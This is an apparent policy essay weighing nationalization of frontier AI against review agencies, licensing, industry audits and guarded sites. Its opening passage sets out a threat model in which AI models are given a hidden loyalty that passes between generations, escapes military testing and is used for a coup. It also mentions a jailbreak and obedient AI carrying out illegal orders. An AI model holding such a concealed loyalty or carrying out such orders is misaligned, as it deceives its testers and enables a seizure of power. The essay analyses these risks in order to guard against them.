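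A secret loyalty could spread from one AI model to the next. Suppose the head of a national project replaces most of its researchers with AI that follows his orders. He tells it to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and that model passes it on to its successors. The military tests a later version and finds nothing wrong, because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. Once the military depends on the model, he can use it to take power. He might not need control of most of the military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

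This scenario would take AI far more capable than today's, and armed forces would have to trust it with a great deal. It is a serious objection to having only one leading developer, whether private or public. But it doesn't support leaving developers alone, because the head of a private company could do the same thing.

Courts, legislatures and competing developers could all reduce this danger, within limits. Courts can declare an order illegal, but their rulings have an effect only if people act on them. A machine trained to obey the president might carry out an illegal order that a soldier may refuse. Courts can also be too slow. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within weeks, but her final ruling took nearly six months.

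Congress can withhold money, demand information and give a board real authority. To use these powers well, it needs technical experts who have access to secret projects and do not depend on the executive for their information. Forethought recommends building this expertise in both Congress and the executive branch.

Competing developers can test each other's models for hidden loyalties, and the military can buy from several of them so that one compromised model doesn't affect every military system. Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But having several developers offers little protection if one government can direct them all.

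Forethought wants developers' government contracts to forbid using AI to help with a coup. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the kind at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government would usually be the first to decide whether such a use was lawful. If the state owned the developer, there would be no separate company to object.

### Designs between voluntary promises and ownership

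Supporters of nationalization may argue that companies will defeat any milder rules. Abiri provides some evidence for this. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. China's regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 chatbot rules, although they kept security assessments and registration. In both countries, the belief that AI is strategically vital has helped weaken regulation.

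The same belief can therefore support either a state takeover or almost no regulation. Abiri rejects the argument for deregulation, partly because he thinks well-designed rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. However, much of the research on how rules affect innovation is about environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI.

Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models. It would apply the same process to every developer and have emergency powers it could match to the size of the problem. In June, such an agency could have repeated Amazon's jailbreak on Fable 5 and on competing models, then ordered Anthropic to block the jailbreak if it posed a new danger. Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have appealed.

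Critics may object that industry or the president would capture the agency. Rasser replies that June's improvised process was already a form of capture. This is a good criticism of the current system, but it does not show that a new agency would stay independent. Rasser wants the agency to have safeguards against capture and enough funding, and the details of both would matter greatly.

A licensing system would go further by requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model or training a much more capable one. The Civitas Institute argues that only Congress can make vetting mandatory, and that the president may not do so alone if Congress fails to act. According to Ackerman, Anthropic, itself a developer, is promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A threshold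 for blocking a release does not by itself excuse smaller harms, though Ackerman reads this one as permission to harm up to 50 people.

Companies have also proposed lighter arrangements. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) suggests that an industry-backed organization under federal oversight should set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Walker is a senior executive at Google, one of the companies the organization would audit.

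The government could also guard frontier AI without running it. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes that the Army built and protected the original Manhattan Project's secret sites while scientists made the breakthroughs. In a modern version, the state could guard data centers and help vet their staff, while a private company decided what to train.

Another possibility is a partnership among allied governments and companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores whether governments should develop AGI together, but describes most of the series as unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to continue.

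| Design | What it could fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review agency with emergency powers | Untested accusations, secret reasons and excessive remedies | Capture by industry or the president; the military's access to models |
| Licensing | A single executive's power to release a dangerous model | Theft; delays; an advantage for companies that can afford lawyers |
| Industry body that verifies audits | The lack of shared safety standards | Developers that refuse to take part |
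| Guarded sites with private ownership | Theft of weights and attacks on data centers | Who may use the models, and for what |
| Partnership among allies | One government's power over everyone else's access | Disputes over military use; more copies to protect |

Governments can combine these designs. For example, a review agency could test models while the military guards the sites where developers keep model weights. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now but build their capacity to act. A government that hires skilled testers today would be better able to judge an alarming claim about a model next year, and would have less reason to either ignore the claim or shut the model down.

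### Matching the remedy to the danger

The risk of theft justifies security standards, staff vetting and perhaps armed guards. It is not a reason for officials to choose a developer's research projects, just as the risk of robbery is not a reason for the police to decide which loans a bank makes.

The risk that a new model could attack power grids justifies independent testing and, if voluntary promises fail, legal authority to delay its release. The testers do not need to own the model. If an army depends on a model, it can pay the developer for guaranteed access. If the developer refuses, a law could require that access without giving officials control of the rest of the company.

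Supporters of state-directed research have to show that private research is neglecting something the country needs or is likely to produce something dangerous, and that officials would choose better. A navy that needs a model to interpret radar data can usually pay a developer to make one. If the danger is AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, a legal limit on that kind of training would address it more directly than a government research plan.

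Justifying state ownership requires showing that laws and contracts cannot achieve the same result. They could fall short if developers repeatedly hid dangerous models from inspectors, or if every capable company refused to supply the military during a war. Neither had happened by December 2026. The United States had also not tried mandatory testing or the kind of review agency Rasser proposes, so there was little evidence that milder measures would not be enough.
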